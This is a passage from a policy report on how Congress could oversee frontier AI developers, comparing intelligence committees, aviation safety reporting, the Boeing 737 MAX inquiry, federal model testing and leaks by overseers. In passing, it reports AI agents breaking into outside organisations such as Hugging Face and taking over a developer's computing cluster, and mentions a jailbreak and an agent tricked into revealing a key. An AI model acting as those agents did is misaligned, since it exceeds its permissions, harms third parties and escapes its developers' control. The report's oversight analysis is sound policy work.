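The rules for restricted programmes are a better model in one respect, because they require agencies to tell overseers what exists. Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, each intelligence agency must give Congress a yearly list of the compartments within its controlled access programmes, including closed ones. It cannot create or spend money on a new compartment until it has notified Congress. A developer's equivalent would be a list of every model in use inside the company. Without one, an overseer would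 probably not have known to ask about OpenAI's unreleased IM1 before the Hugging Face attack.

U.S. law lets the Pentagon limit who in Congress sees its most sensitive information, but does not let it withhold that information from everyone there. Under *10 USC 119*, the defence secretary can omit details from the regular reports but must then give them, with the reasons for omitting them, to the leaders of the relevant committees and subcommittees, at most twelve people. Another section of the U.S. Code, *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, applies a similar rule to another group of restricted programmes. Since 2021 it has also barred the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence from reducing the defence committees' access to classified programmes. For special access programmes at some other departments, the Code requires officials to notify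 the leaders of Congress.

Committees with exclusive access tend to guard it. In 1984 the Government Accountability Office asked the CIA for three intelligence estimates that it needed for another committee's work. The CIA replied that the office would have to go through the intelligence committees. The committees agreed with the CIA because they had come to see the office as a possible competitor. An AI committee could easily treat METR or a state attorney general the same way, so a law creating such a committee should state that its access does not replace anyone else's.

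### Proposals for a committee on AI

Several members of Congress have wanted a specialised committee on AI. Jay Obernolte, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, was pushing for a House select committee in February 2025, according to Axios' *What we're hearing* (2025). FedScoop's *California Republican looks to codify NAIRR, establish select committee on AI* listed it among his top priorities for that Congress. MeriTalk reported that Mike Waltz, then a Republican representative from Florida, called for "a very small and select committee" of the members who best understood AI, which would cut across existing jurisdictions.

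Obernolte's select committee would bring the expertise together, but creating it would not oblige any company to show it anything. His bill, the FRONTIER Act, would not create that duty either, since it would normally give Congress only anonymised totals. The briefing that Ogles and Ramirez requested in July 2026 was closer to what the intelligence committees receive, but OpenAI had no duty to provide it.

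Congress could instead create one committee for both houses, as it did for nuclear energy. The 9/11 Commission suggested this for intelligence in 2004, but neither chamber included it in the reforms passed that autumn. The Senate's intelligence committee and the Iran-contra investigators had already rejected the idea. With a joint committee, AI developers would need to trust only one group of members and staff. But Green and Rosenthal found that the nuclear committee left Congress with fewer alternatives, because both houses received the same proposal. The nuclear committee also never operated while different parties controlled the two houses. Two committees would be more trouble for developers, but one could notice what the other had missed.

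### Why AI developers are different

The intelligence laws bind government departments and agencies, not private companies. If a developer did intelligence work for an agency, the agency would have to keep the committees informed of that work, but the committees would learn nothing from this about the company's other models.

Congress could put the duty on a regulator instead. In 1946 it required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the joint committee informed, rather than asking the committee to collect reports from every laboratory. A short amendment to the FRONTIER Act could require its new Under Secretary of Commerce to keep a named committee fully and currently informed and to hand over the auditors' unredacted reports on request. This seems the most practical version of the idea, because it would give legislators the evidence without a separate reporting system. But the committee would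 learn only what the regulator had learned, and might have to fight the executive branch to get it.

A direct duty on developers would avoid that problem but would need stronger enforcement. The 1980 Act had no criminal penalties for officials who failed to comply, but an intelligence agency has other reasons to cooperate, since it answers to the president and needs money from Congress every year. A developer might treat a duty with no penalty much as OpenAI treated Casar's letter. Fines like those in the FRONTIER Act would make the duty harder to ignore.

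Most of the developers' evidence is unclassified, so the rules that protect intelligence would not automatically cover it. The government could try to classify more of it, but this might stop evaluators such as METR from reading or publishing it, and make it harder to warn victims. It would be better to leave the records unclassified and have each house adopt its own confidentiality rule for them, with penalties like those in Resolution 400 for legislators who disclose them.

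The procedure for releasing secrets would need more thought. A president who objects to publication is an elected official judging the national interest, whereas a developer that objects may be protecting a victim or its own reputation. It would be strange to require a vote of the full Senate to overrule a company's worry about bad publicity. A committee could instead ask a government cybersecurity agency whether publishing a log would help attackers, and decide for itself whether the company's other objections justified keeping the log secret.

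The lack of budget control is the hardest difference to fix. Congress does not fund the developers' research, so it cannot stop that research by withholding money. An intelligence agency can begin an operation without the intelligence committees' approval, but the committees can cut its budget afterwards. An AI committee that learned of a dangerous model could alert a regulator, propose a law or try to make the evidence public, but the company might release the model before any of these steps had an effect. Congress could give the committee comparable power by forbidding developers to use a new model, even internally, until they had notified the committee. That would be a major restriction on private research, and many people who support telling Congress more would oppose it.

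Developers also compete with each other in a way that intelligence agencies do not. If OpenAI and Anthropic both had to tell a committee everything, it would hold information that each company would want about the other, and much of it would have little to do with safety. The legislators would not need Anthropic's customer list or details of its next product to find out why its models had broken into three organisations.

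## The case for keeping access narrow

Advocates of narrow access would show an overseer only the records needed to answer a stated question, usually in confidence and sometimes after a delay. They worry that wider access would help thieves and attackers, give plaintiffs material for lawsuits, and discourage staff from writing down what they think.

### Theft and attack details

Each extra copy of a dangerous record gives a thief another place to look. Suppose each organisation holding a copy has an independent 2% chance of losing it in a given year. The yearly risk of at least one loss is then about 18% with ten holders and 64% with fifty. The 2% is invented, but the risk grows quickly with the number of holders for any plausible figure.

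Federal offices are obvious targets for hackers. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which handled background checks on federal employees, disclosed that hackers had taken records on 21.5 million people, and American officials blamed China. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive details about AI models in federal systems could similarly attract attackers.

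Some of what those offices handle would be very useful to a thief. Developers often give federal testers models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the government's standards agency. A rival state could also learn attack techniques and training methods from a transcript, though a transcript is less dangerous than a model.

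This is a strong argument against publishing everything or sending copies to many offices, but a much weaker one against letting people read records where the developer already keeps them. The METR and Redwood investigators who worked on OpenAI's premises added people who might be careless or disloyal, but they did not need to create another archive. The developer's own archive is not perfectly safe either, since OpenAI's agents took over one of its computing clusters in July.

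### Lawsuits

If an engineer writes that her team ignored an alert, a future plaintiff can use that as good evidence of negligence. Companies have reason to worry about this, because two states have subpoenaed OpenAI over its agents' conduct and a nonprofit is suing the company over the Hugging Face intrusion.

But plaintiffs can ask a court for a company's records whether or not Congress has seen them. Withholding a log from a committee therefore protects the company less than it might seem, unless the committee would have published the log.

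Congress addressed a version of this problem in air accident investigations by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, although plaintiffs can still use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI could stop plaintiffs from using an overseer's conclusions without hiding the facts from anyone. But victims such as Hugging Face would lose some useful evidence.

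### Whether disclosure makes people less candid

The claim that staff put less in writing when they expect politicians to read it is empirical. It applies to emails, minutes, complaints and risk assessments, but hardly to test scores and transcripts, which software records automatically. A company could still decide to keep the scores and transcripts for a shorter time.

Some of the best evidence that outside access can make internal discussion less candid comes from the Federal Reserve. For years its interest-rate committee taped its meetings, and most members did not know that staff kept the transcripts. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Fed acknowledged the transcripts and agreed to publish them after five years. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members voiced disagreement less often afterwards. Hansen, McMahon and Prat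 (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, also found more conformity among less experienced members. But they found that those members also prepared better, covering more topics and citing more data, and concluded that this probably mattered more than the conformity.

So publicity seems to make people more guarded, even when it comes five years later. But the Fed's members were senior officials speaking in a meeting, and nobody was going to punish them for what they said. An engineer at OpenAI has more to fear, especially since Alabama demanded the name of everyone who raised a safety concern.

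### How American aviation protects safety reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead.

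The United States now has several such programmes.

| Programme | Who reports | Protection from punishment | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others, to NASA | FAA normally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reports within ten days and has no recent violations; accidents and crimes do not qualify | NASA removes names and publishes many reports in an open database |
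| Aviation Safety Action Program | Airline employees, to a committee of the airline, the FAA and usually a union | FAA takes no legal action on reports the committee accepts; deliberate or criminal acts do not qualify | The committee; the public cannot obtain reports through records requests |
| Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program | Airlines and other companies, to the FAA | FAA forgoes a fine if the company reports before the agency finds out, and fixes the cause | Mainly the FAA |
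| Flight Operational Quality Assurance | Airlines, from flight-recorder data | FAA does not use the data for enforcement, except over criminal or deliberate acts | The FAA sees combined data without identities |

NASA received about 400 reports a month early on and now receives many thousands. Protection probably explains part of the increase, but air traffic has also grown, more people know about the system, and filing a report online is easy. The waiver also gives pilots who have made a mistake a selfish reason to file.

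Denmark offers a clearer comparison. In 2001 it passed a law that made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and shielded controllers from punishment for what they reported. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, wrote in 2003 that Naviair had received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. It is hard to attribute such a large and sudden increase to anything but the law. But because the law introduced confidentiality and immunity together, the increase does not show which mattered more.

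Aviation therefore supports the candour argument, but only for keeping the reporter's identity secret. NASA protects that identity and lets anyone read what went wrong. Alongside these programmes, operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. An AI equivalent would protect an engineer who admitted leaving a test environment connected to the internet, but her employer would still have to report that a model had used the connection to break into someone's systems.

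Companies can abuse protections for voluntary disclosure. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted this as a voluntary disclosure, and the airline kept flying the planes for about another week. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in 2008 the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

### What Boeing's records revealed

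The Boeing 737 MAX case is the best reason to doubt that voluntary reports are enough. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for eighteen months and obtained about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes several things Boeing knew that the FAA did not.

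In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

Minutes from June 2013 record a worry that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more demanding certification and training. Boeing's staff decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. The company had a financial reason to avoid extra training, since it had promised Southwest a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator time.

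A protected reporting programme might have prompted one of Boeing's employees to speak up, but nobody could have relied on that happening. Boeing benefited from the FAA's ignorance, and the committee learned what had happened only by getting the internal records. This is close to the situation with OpenAI, whose decision to restart its evaluations on 8 July is still unexplained.

The Boeing case also offers evidence on both sides of the candour argument. Some employees wrote bluntly, presumably because they never expected Congress to read their messages. People at other companies may have become more careful since, and if so, the next investigation will find less. But the committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016 of the employees who checked the company's work on the FAA's behalf, in which 39% reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting such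 pressure. Those employees were afraid of their own company, so keeping its records from Congress would not have made them more willing to speak up.

### Federal testing under voluntary agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, comes closest to narrow access in practice. It tests models under agreements with their developers. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when it announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

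On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that added a second channel. It calls for a classified test of models' hacking abilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". It also tells agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could show the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order requires appropriate terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and does not authorise a licensing requirement.

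Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that during the review the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. These security terms sound sensible, and a committee that wanted to read developers' transcripts could adopt all of them.

The framework would probably have missed the Hugging Face attack, though, because the review period counts back from a planned release and OpenAI used IM1 only internally. Axios reported that officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) reports that the final framework had no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release.

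### The dispute over secrecy

CAISI used to publish some of its findings, including security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In June, Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new order. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepts that adversaries might steal American technology, but asks the administration to let the centre publish its research where possible. His position is reasonable, because a warning that a model is easy to hijack can protect its users without giving anyone a working attack.

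On 3 August five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, sent a letter making a broader complaint (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. The department cited a national security concern but did not disclose what it was, and it was later described as a narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). The department lifted the restrictions after eighteen days of private negotiations with Anthropic.

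The senators acknowledged that the government might have had real security concerns. But they argued that opaque and unpredictable decisions would push customers towards Chinese models, and that the executive branch must keep Congress fully informed when it uses powers that Congress delegated. They asked nine questions, including what standards the government applied, what legal authority it relied on, whether independent experts could take part in testing, and how a company could appeal. They also asked how officials recorded changes that they informally told developers to make. The senators wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with any secrets kept in a classified annex.

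No reply appears to be public. The day the senators wrote, a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete and that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials showed it to invited companies, which could not scan or photograph it and have since relied largely on memory. On 6 October, Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reported that two Democratic senators were asking about industry's influence on the document, which the administration still had not released.

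Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and said the framework is still evolving, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told her there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". His distinction seems right, because a developer that knew the exact test could train a model to score just below the threshold, while knowing which office conducts the review would help nobody cheat. Secrecy may also weaken the programme. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a worry that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

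The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It wanted the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind the process (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 60 pages it had found and said it could not release even parts of them (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*).

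The office has stronger reasons for withholding some records than others. Twenty-eight of them are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model early. The office says it derived the names from confidential customer lists, and publishing them would also show hackers whom to target. Withholding the seven-page framework is harder to justify. The office invoked the exemption for classified national security information, although the official's remark in August had implied that the document was unclassified. The government may have classified the framework later, but it had already shown it to several companies.

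The case for secrecy is weakest for the legal authority, because an attacker would gain nothing from learning which statute the government relies on. The only record the office identified on that subject is a draft executive order from May, which it withheld as privileged.

None of this settles what Congress can see, because the Freedom of Information Act does not authorize withholding information from Congress. A committee could ask for the framework in confidence, and the administration would need grounds outside the Act to refuse.

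The testing centre has become less independent. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had stopped publishing research, had no permanent leader, and had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings, and outsiders cannot tell whether they are right without published results. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

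### Which limits are justified

Delaying disclosure is easy to defend if the delay has an end date. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the vendor fixes it in time, the team waits another 30 days so users can install the fix. An AI developer could withhold the dangerous part of a transcript on similar terms. Anthropic promised to release its remaining transcripts but set no deadline.

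Removing attack details is also reasonable. An overseer trying to find out whether a model knew it was attacking a real company needs to read the model's reasoning before and after the attack, but seldom needs the code it used or the passwords it stole. The evidence on candour supports removing names from published records as well. A committee may still need those names in private, since someone has to explain why the evaluations continued after two alerts.

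Secure reading rooms address much of the worry about theft. American courts already use something similar in software disputes, where one company's outside lawyers and experts inspect a competitor's source code on a computer with no internet connection and can print only small parts of it. If competitors can accept this while suing each other, AI developers can probably accept it for congressional staff. But a developer's full logs are too long for anyone to read, so the room would need its own search tools and AI models.

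The arguments for narrow access do not justify withholding a count of incidents. The yearly numbers Casar requested from OpenAI would contain no attack code, victims' data or employees' names. They could embarrass OpenAI or prompt a lawsuit, but so could almost any evidence that something had gone wrong.

A better objection is that incident counts can mislead, because a company that searches carefully will find more than one that barely looks. A company can deal with this by defining what it counted and saying how much it searched. Anthropic did at least say in July how many runs it had reviewed.

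## How often overseers have leaked

When a developer shows its logs to a committee, someone who reads them may leak their contents, or someone else may break in and steal them. Opponents of wider access tend to stress the risk of leaks, and they can cite several well-known examples from Congress.

| Case | What got out | Who disclosed it | Harm made public | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pike report, 1976 | A House committee's secret report on intelligence failures, costs and covert operations | Never identified | No specific loss | None for the leaker |
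| Iran-contra draft, 1987 | An unclassified draft that the Senate intelligence committee had voted not to release | Senator Patrick Leahy, who showed it to an NBC reporter | None | He left the committee |
| Guatemala, 1995 | The CIA had paid a Guatemalan colonel linked to two killings | Representative Robert Torricelli | Disputed | None for Torricelli |
| September 11 intercepts, 2002 | Two messages that the National Security Agency intercepted the day before the attacks and translated two days later | Never proved; investigators suspected Senator Richard Shelby, who denied it | Officials feared exposing a source; no loss made public | None |
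| James Wolfe, 2018 | Committee business, including a subpoena to a witness in the Russia inquiry | Wolfe, the Senate intelligence committee's security director | None charged | Two months in prison for lying to the FBI |

### What the congressional cases show

Daniel Schorr, a CBS journalist, gave a version of the Pike report to the Village Voice, which published it 18 days after the House voted to suppress the report. Snider records that the House ethics committee held 11 days of hearings and made every member of Pike's committee and 32 of its staff testify, but never found Schorr's source. Pike's staff had given the CIA a draft in January, so the leak could have come from outside Congress.

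Leahy's case, one of several leaks that StrategyPage's hostile *Selective Secrets* (2006) attributes to him, is less serious than its reputation suggests. The draft he showed NBC was unclassified, and he defied a committee's decision to keep it private but did not expose an agent. AI developers should still take the case seriously, because most of their evidence is also unclassified and may be protected only by a committee's decision to keep it private.

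Torricelli revealed that a CIA informant was linked to the deaths of an American innkeeper and of a guerrilla leader married to an American lawyer. He told the House that "several members of the executive branch" had brought him the information, according to the Congressional Record's *Call for Clarification of Ethics Committee's Rules*. The ethics committee took no action against him because the scope of the House's new secrecy oath had been unclear. Richard Nuccio, a State Department official who had talked to him, lost his security clearance.

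StrategyPage claims that the disclosure damaged several CIA operations because other informants with shady pasts stopped cooperating. That is plausible, but the effect of the disclosure is hard to separate from the effect of the CIA's response. The agency's new director, John Deutch, disciplined several employees over the affair and introduced new rules for recruiting informants who had abused human rights, and the CIA may also have lost some sources as a result.

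The 2002 leak did involve a secret. The intercepted messages said, roughly, that the match was about to begin and that the next day was zero hour. News organisations reported them soon after the NSA's director had testified to the inquiry in private. The story was embarrassing because the agency had translated the messages too late, but al-Qaeda could also have learned from the quotes which of its conversations the Americans were hearing. The Justice Department brought no charges, and the Senate ethics committee dropped the case against Shelby in 2005.

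Wolfe had looked after the Senate committee's secrets for nearly three decades, so his conviction raises doubts about relying on vetted staff. But he pleaded guilty to lying about his contacts with reporters, and prosecutors did not charge him with disclosing classified information.

Two less famous disclosures came from committees that did not specialise in secrets. In one, in July 1992, Henry Gonzalez, who chaired the House banking committee, put information from a top-secret CIA document into the published record of the House. A resolution in the Congressional Record quotes a letter in which the CIA's director told Gonzalez he would ask for a damage assessment. There is no public evidence of harm in these cases, but agencies rarely publish damage assessments, so harm may still have occurred.

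In the other episode, in 1987, CIA analysts briefed several committees on an alleged sale of submarine-quieting technology to the Soviet Union by Toshiba and a Norwegian firm. According to CIA's *Sharing Secrets with Lawmakers*, a 1997 study by Snider, the agency kept briefing a small group of House members who wanted sanctions, and the most damning information then reached the press. The study does not identify who leaked it, but members pressing for action against a company have an obvious reason to want the evidence made public.

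In most of these cases, the leaked material was politically useful because it showed that an agency had failed, broken the rules or worked with criminals. A politician has little use for the code that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face, but an internal memo dismissing a warning would make news. Leaks by overseers therefore seem more likely to embarrass a developer than to help an attacker, though the intercepts show that a politically useful story can also reveal something dangerous.

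### Whether the executive branch leaks more

Many observers think the executive branch leaks more than Congress does. Testimony published by the Cato Institute asserts that the executive branch is "widely recognized as the origin of most leaks of secrets", but doesn't count them. Better evidence comes from the intelligence agencies, which had reason to complain about Congress. Snider interviewed their staff for a 1997 CIA study and found that they gave Congress high marks for protecting intelligence. Apart from a handful of well-known and mostly old examples, none of them could point to a leak by a member or aide. Nobody he interviewed thought the problem was serious enough to justify telling Congress less.

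Snider had been general counsel to the Senate intelligence committee, so he may have been sympathetic to Congress. His interviewees could only report leaks they knew about. The study is almost thirty years old, and politics has become more partisan since. Snider wrote in a later history that the first chairmen of the permanent intelligence committees believed working quietly and across party lines would reduce the temptation to leak.

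Executive officials leak often. In a survey of former senior federal officials published in 1986, 42% said they had at least once thought it appropriate to leak information to the press. Not all of these leaks involved classified material. The law professor David Pozen cites the survey in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), where he argues that presidents tolerate many leaks because leaks help them govern.

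The executive branch's larger number of leaks does not show that its people are less trustworthy. About four million people hold US security clearances, most of them outside Congress, while Congress has 535 voting members and far fewer cleared staff than the executive branch. Even if both groups were equally discreet, the executive branch would produce nearly all the leaks. A fair comparison would measure leaks against the number of people who had access to each secret, but nobody appears to have those figures.

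Investigators seldom find out who leaked, so any estimate of how many leaks came from each branch is partly guesswork. When Dennis Blair became director of national intelligence in 2009, he asked how often the government had prosecuted leakers. The answer, the New York Times later reported, was that agencies had referred 153 cases to the Justice Department in four years and none had led to an indictment. A congressional aide interviewed for the CIA study compared leaking to speeding on a freeway where no one is writing tickets.

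Accusations don't reliably show how often overseers have leaked. In its 2018 *Request for Investigation of Rep. Devin Nunes and HPSCI Staff*, the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability asked the Office of Congressional Ethics to examine whether the House intelligence committee's chairman and majority staff had leaked information given to the committee. Such a complaint doesn't prove a leak, but a count of only proven leaks will be too low. Agencies and congressional committees also each have a motive to blame the other for leaks that may have been their own.

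Intelligence agencies have kept sharing secrets with Congress despite its leaks, but the leaks have been frequent enough that a developer can reasonably ask what would happen to a member who leaked.

### Why courts rarely punish legislators

Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, nobody outside Congress can hold members legally liable for what they say as part of its work. In June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel called a meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings and read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the clause protected Gravel and the aide who helped him prepare for the meeting, but not their arrangements to publish the papers with a private press.

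A senator therefore could not be prosecuted or sued for reading a victim's password aloud from one of Anthropic's transcripts on the Senate floor. The clause would not protect a senator who gave the transcript to a reporter, but prosecutors would still need a law that made this a crime. The Espionage Act covers information about national defence. The Trade Secrets Act, which punishes federal employees for disclosing business secrets, does not clearly apply to members of Congress.

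Each house of Congress can discipline its own members. Penalties in the U.S. House of Representatives include expulsion, censure, reprimand, fines and loss of seniority or committee status. Both houses have rarely used severe penalties against leakers. The Senate last censured a member for disclosing a secret in 1844, after Benjamin Tappan of Ohio gave a newspaper a confidential treaty on annexing Texas.

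Losing access is a more realistic punishment. Leahy gave up his seat on the intelligence committee, and in 1975 the House Armed Services Committee barred Representative Michael Harrington from its secret files after his summary of testimony on CIA operations in Chile reached the press. Losing access may matter to a legislator who has worked for years to join a committee. But a majority could use this punishment to silence a troublesome member of the minority, so an ethics committee with equal numbers from each party should decide whether a leak occurred.

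Congress relies more on prevention. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress*, updated in May 2026, explains that every House member must swear not to disclose classified information before seeing any, but senators do not have to. Staff in both chambers need a clearance and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. A House member can have at most two cleared personal aides, and neither may see the most restricted intelligence. Staff who break the rules can lose their clearances and their jobs.

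The House intelligence committee can also let House members who don't sit on it read material in full, give them only a briefing, or refuse, and it decides whether they may bring an aide or take notes. The Senate intelligence committee keeps a written record of what it passes to other senators. A committee reading AI developers' unclassified records could sensibly take the same precautions.

### Theft from regulators

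A thief can take an entire archive, far more than the one document or few facts that a legislator who talks usually reveals. In 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which examines banks, discovered that hackers had gained access to roughly 150,000 of its emails, including those of senior officials and international banking supervisors, according to Fortune (2025). SC Media's *Hackers accessed 150,000 emails of 100 US bank regulators at OCC* reports that the messages went back to June 2023.

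The OCC (2025) noticed unusual activity on 11 February and shut the intruders out the next day. It gave public notice two weeks later, but did not tell Congress until 8 April that the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition, gathered during its examinations. Its acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". According to Fortune, Bloomberg saw a draft letter to Congress in which the agency's chief information officer wrote that the breach was likely to cause "demonstrable harm to public confidence".

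JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon responded to the breach by significantly reducing the information they sent the OCC electronically, according to BeyondMachines' *U.S. Treasury's Comptroller reports email breach exposed sensitive financial institution data*. The Paypers' *Banks restrict data transfers to OCC amid cybersecurity concerns* adds that Bank of America reportedly switched to channels it considered safer, and that the agency had still not told every affected bank what the hackers might have seen. The OCC has a legal right to inspect these banks, so it could insist on getting the information some other way, but an evaluator or committee that depended on an AI developer's goodwill might lose its access.

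Other American regulators have had similar trouble. In 2016 hackers entered the filing system of the Securities and Exchange Commission and took companies' unpublished earnings reports, which traders allegedly used to make at least $4.1 million. In January 2024 hackers broke into a tool run by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, that chemical plants used to file their security plans and assessments of their own weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that anyone had removed the files, but it warned the plants that someone might have seen them. An AI developer's incident record is similar to those assessments because it shows where the company's defences failed.

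These cases don't show that regulators are worse at security than the companies they supervise, since OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to notice intrusions by their own models for weeks or months. But a developer can't control how well an overseer guards the evidence it receives.

### How METR protects developers' information

Evaluators also hold developers' secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public material to information that only a few people at METR can see. When a developer gives METR an unreleased model, METR assigns it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only researchers working on that model's evaluation can see its output.

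Much of the policy concerns careless talk. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them that the title of a calendar event may appear on a screen outside a meeting room, and that denying that they have access to one model can reveal which others they have. Under the policy, they should not bet on prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses and reviews what went wrong.

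This discretion has a drawback for overseers. METR asks staff to base comments about developers on public information and, except in official communications, to avoid blanket statements such as "no company has a model close to being able to do this task". A legislator might find such a statement useful. METR can still provide it in a published report, but an informal conversation with one of its researchers may be less informative than the legislator expects.

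METR published the policy in February 2026 and had two security incidents within three months. In March, attackers found an application that a researcher had written with AI and put online. A flaw had silently disabled its login check. The attackers got an agent to reveal a key to publicly available AI models and used about $600,000 of free credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because heavy model use and strange errors are routine in its evaluations, and because there was no bill to show the increase.

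The researcher's own security failed, but the attackers got no sensitive data because the researcher had no access to any. METR's practice of restricting access by project worked well here.

The incident in May was more worrying. Hackers who may have been looking for access to advanced models systematically probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff. At the time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer let outsiders reach unpublished evaluation data. The database behind the viewer should have held nothing sensitive, but someone had accidentally included output from private models. METR (2026) believes nobody took any of it. The attackers had tried that part of the system in passing, and an independent researcher later found and reported the bug. METR had taken the service down during the attack, then put it back online without noticing the bug.

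Strict rules about who may see sensitive transcripts did not protect those stored in the wrong database. METR has since separated its public applications from its internal systems, hired a security lead and expanded its monitoring. It deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing account, although it first showed the post to some of the companies it works with and made minor wording changes in response. METR says the attackers reached nothing in its most sensitive category, which includes information about developers' internal incidents, model architecture and training methods.

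### Safeguards for transcripts and incident records

The main danger with transcripts is theft, and the OCC's breach strengthens the case for letting overseers read them in a secure room without taking copies away. METR's May incident suggests that even with a secure room, the developer should remove live passwords and working attack code, in case someone later puts a file in the wrong place.

A reading room does little to stop people from repeating what they read there. The intercepts that leaked in 2002 were short enough for anyone at the hearing to remember. If readers were few and their names recorded, investigators would know whom to question first, and nondisclosure agreements would give staff a reason to be careful. Any confidentiality rule Congress adopts for company records should suspend access for members found to have leaked them.

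Incident records are shorter, and a committee may need them for months while it questions witnesses. It could reasonably keep copies in a secure office, with victims' names in a separate file. Nobody should send the records by ordinary email, and the committee should return or destroy its copies when the inquiry ends. If someone breaks in, the committee should tell the developer and any victims within days, so they can change passwords and fix the weaknesses the records describe.

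The committee and the developer should also agree early on what members may say in public. One aide told Snider that members had less reason to leak when the CIA and other agencies negotiated a public version with enough information for both sides of a debate. For an AI incident, the public version could include the dates, the number of systems affected and what the company's staff knew.

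## How secret agencies have withheld evidence from their overseers

US intelligence agencies have had a legal duty to keep Congress informed since 1980, but they have still hidden some of their most controversial work from it. Sometimes they told nobody in Congress, and at other times they gave a few legislators limited information under rules that left them unable to do much about it. An AI developer with a similar duty could withhold safety evidence in the same ways.

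### Briefings on warrantless surveillance

Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept international communications without a court order if it had reason to link one party to al-Qaeda. Bush renewed the programme about every 45 days. The public learned of it only when The New York Times reported it in December 2005.

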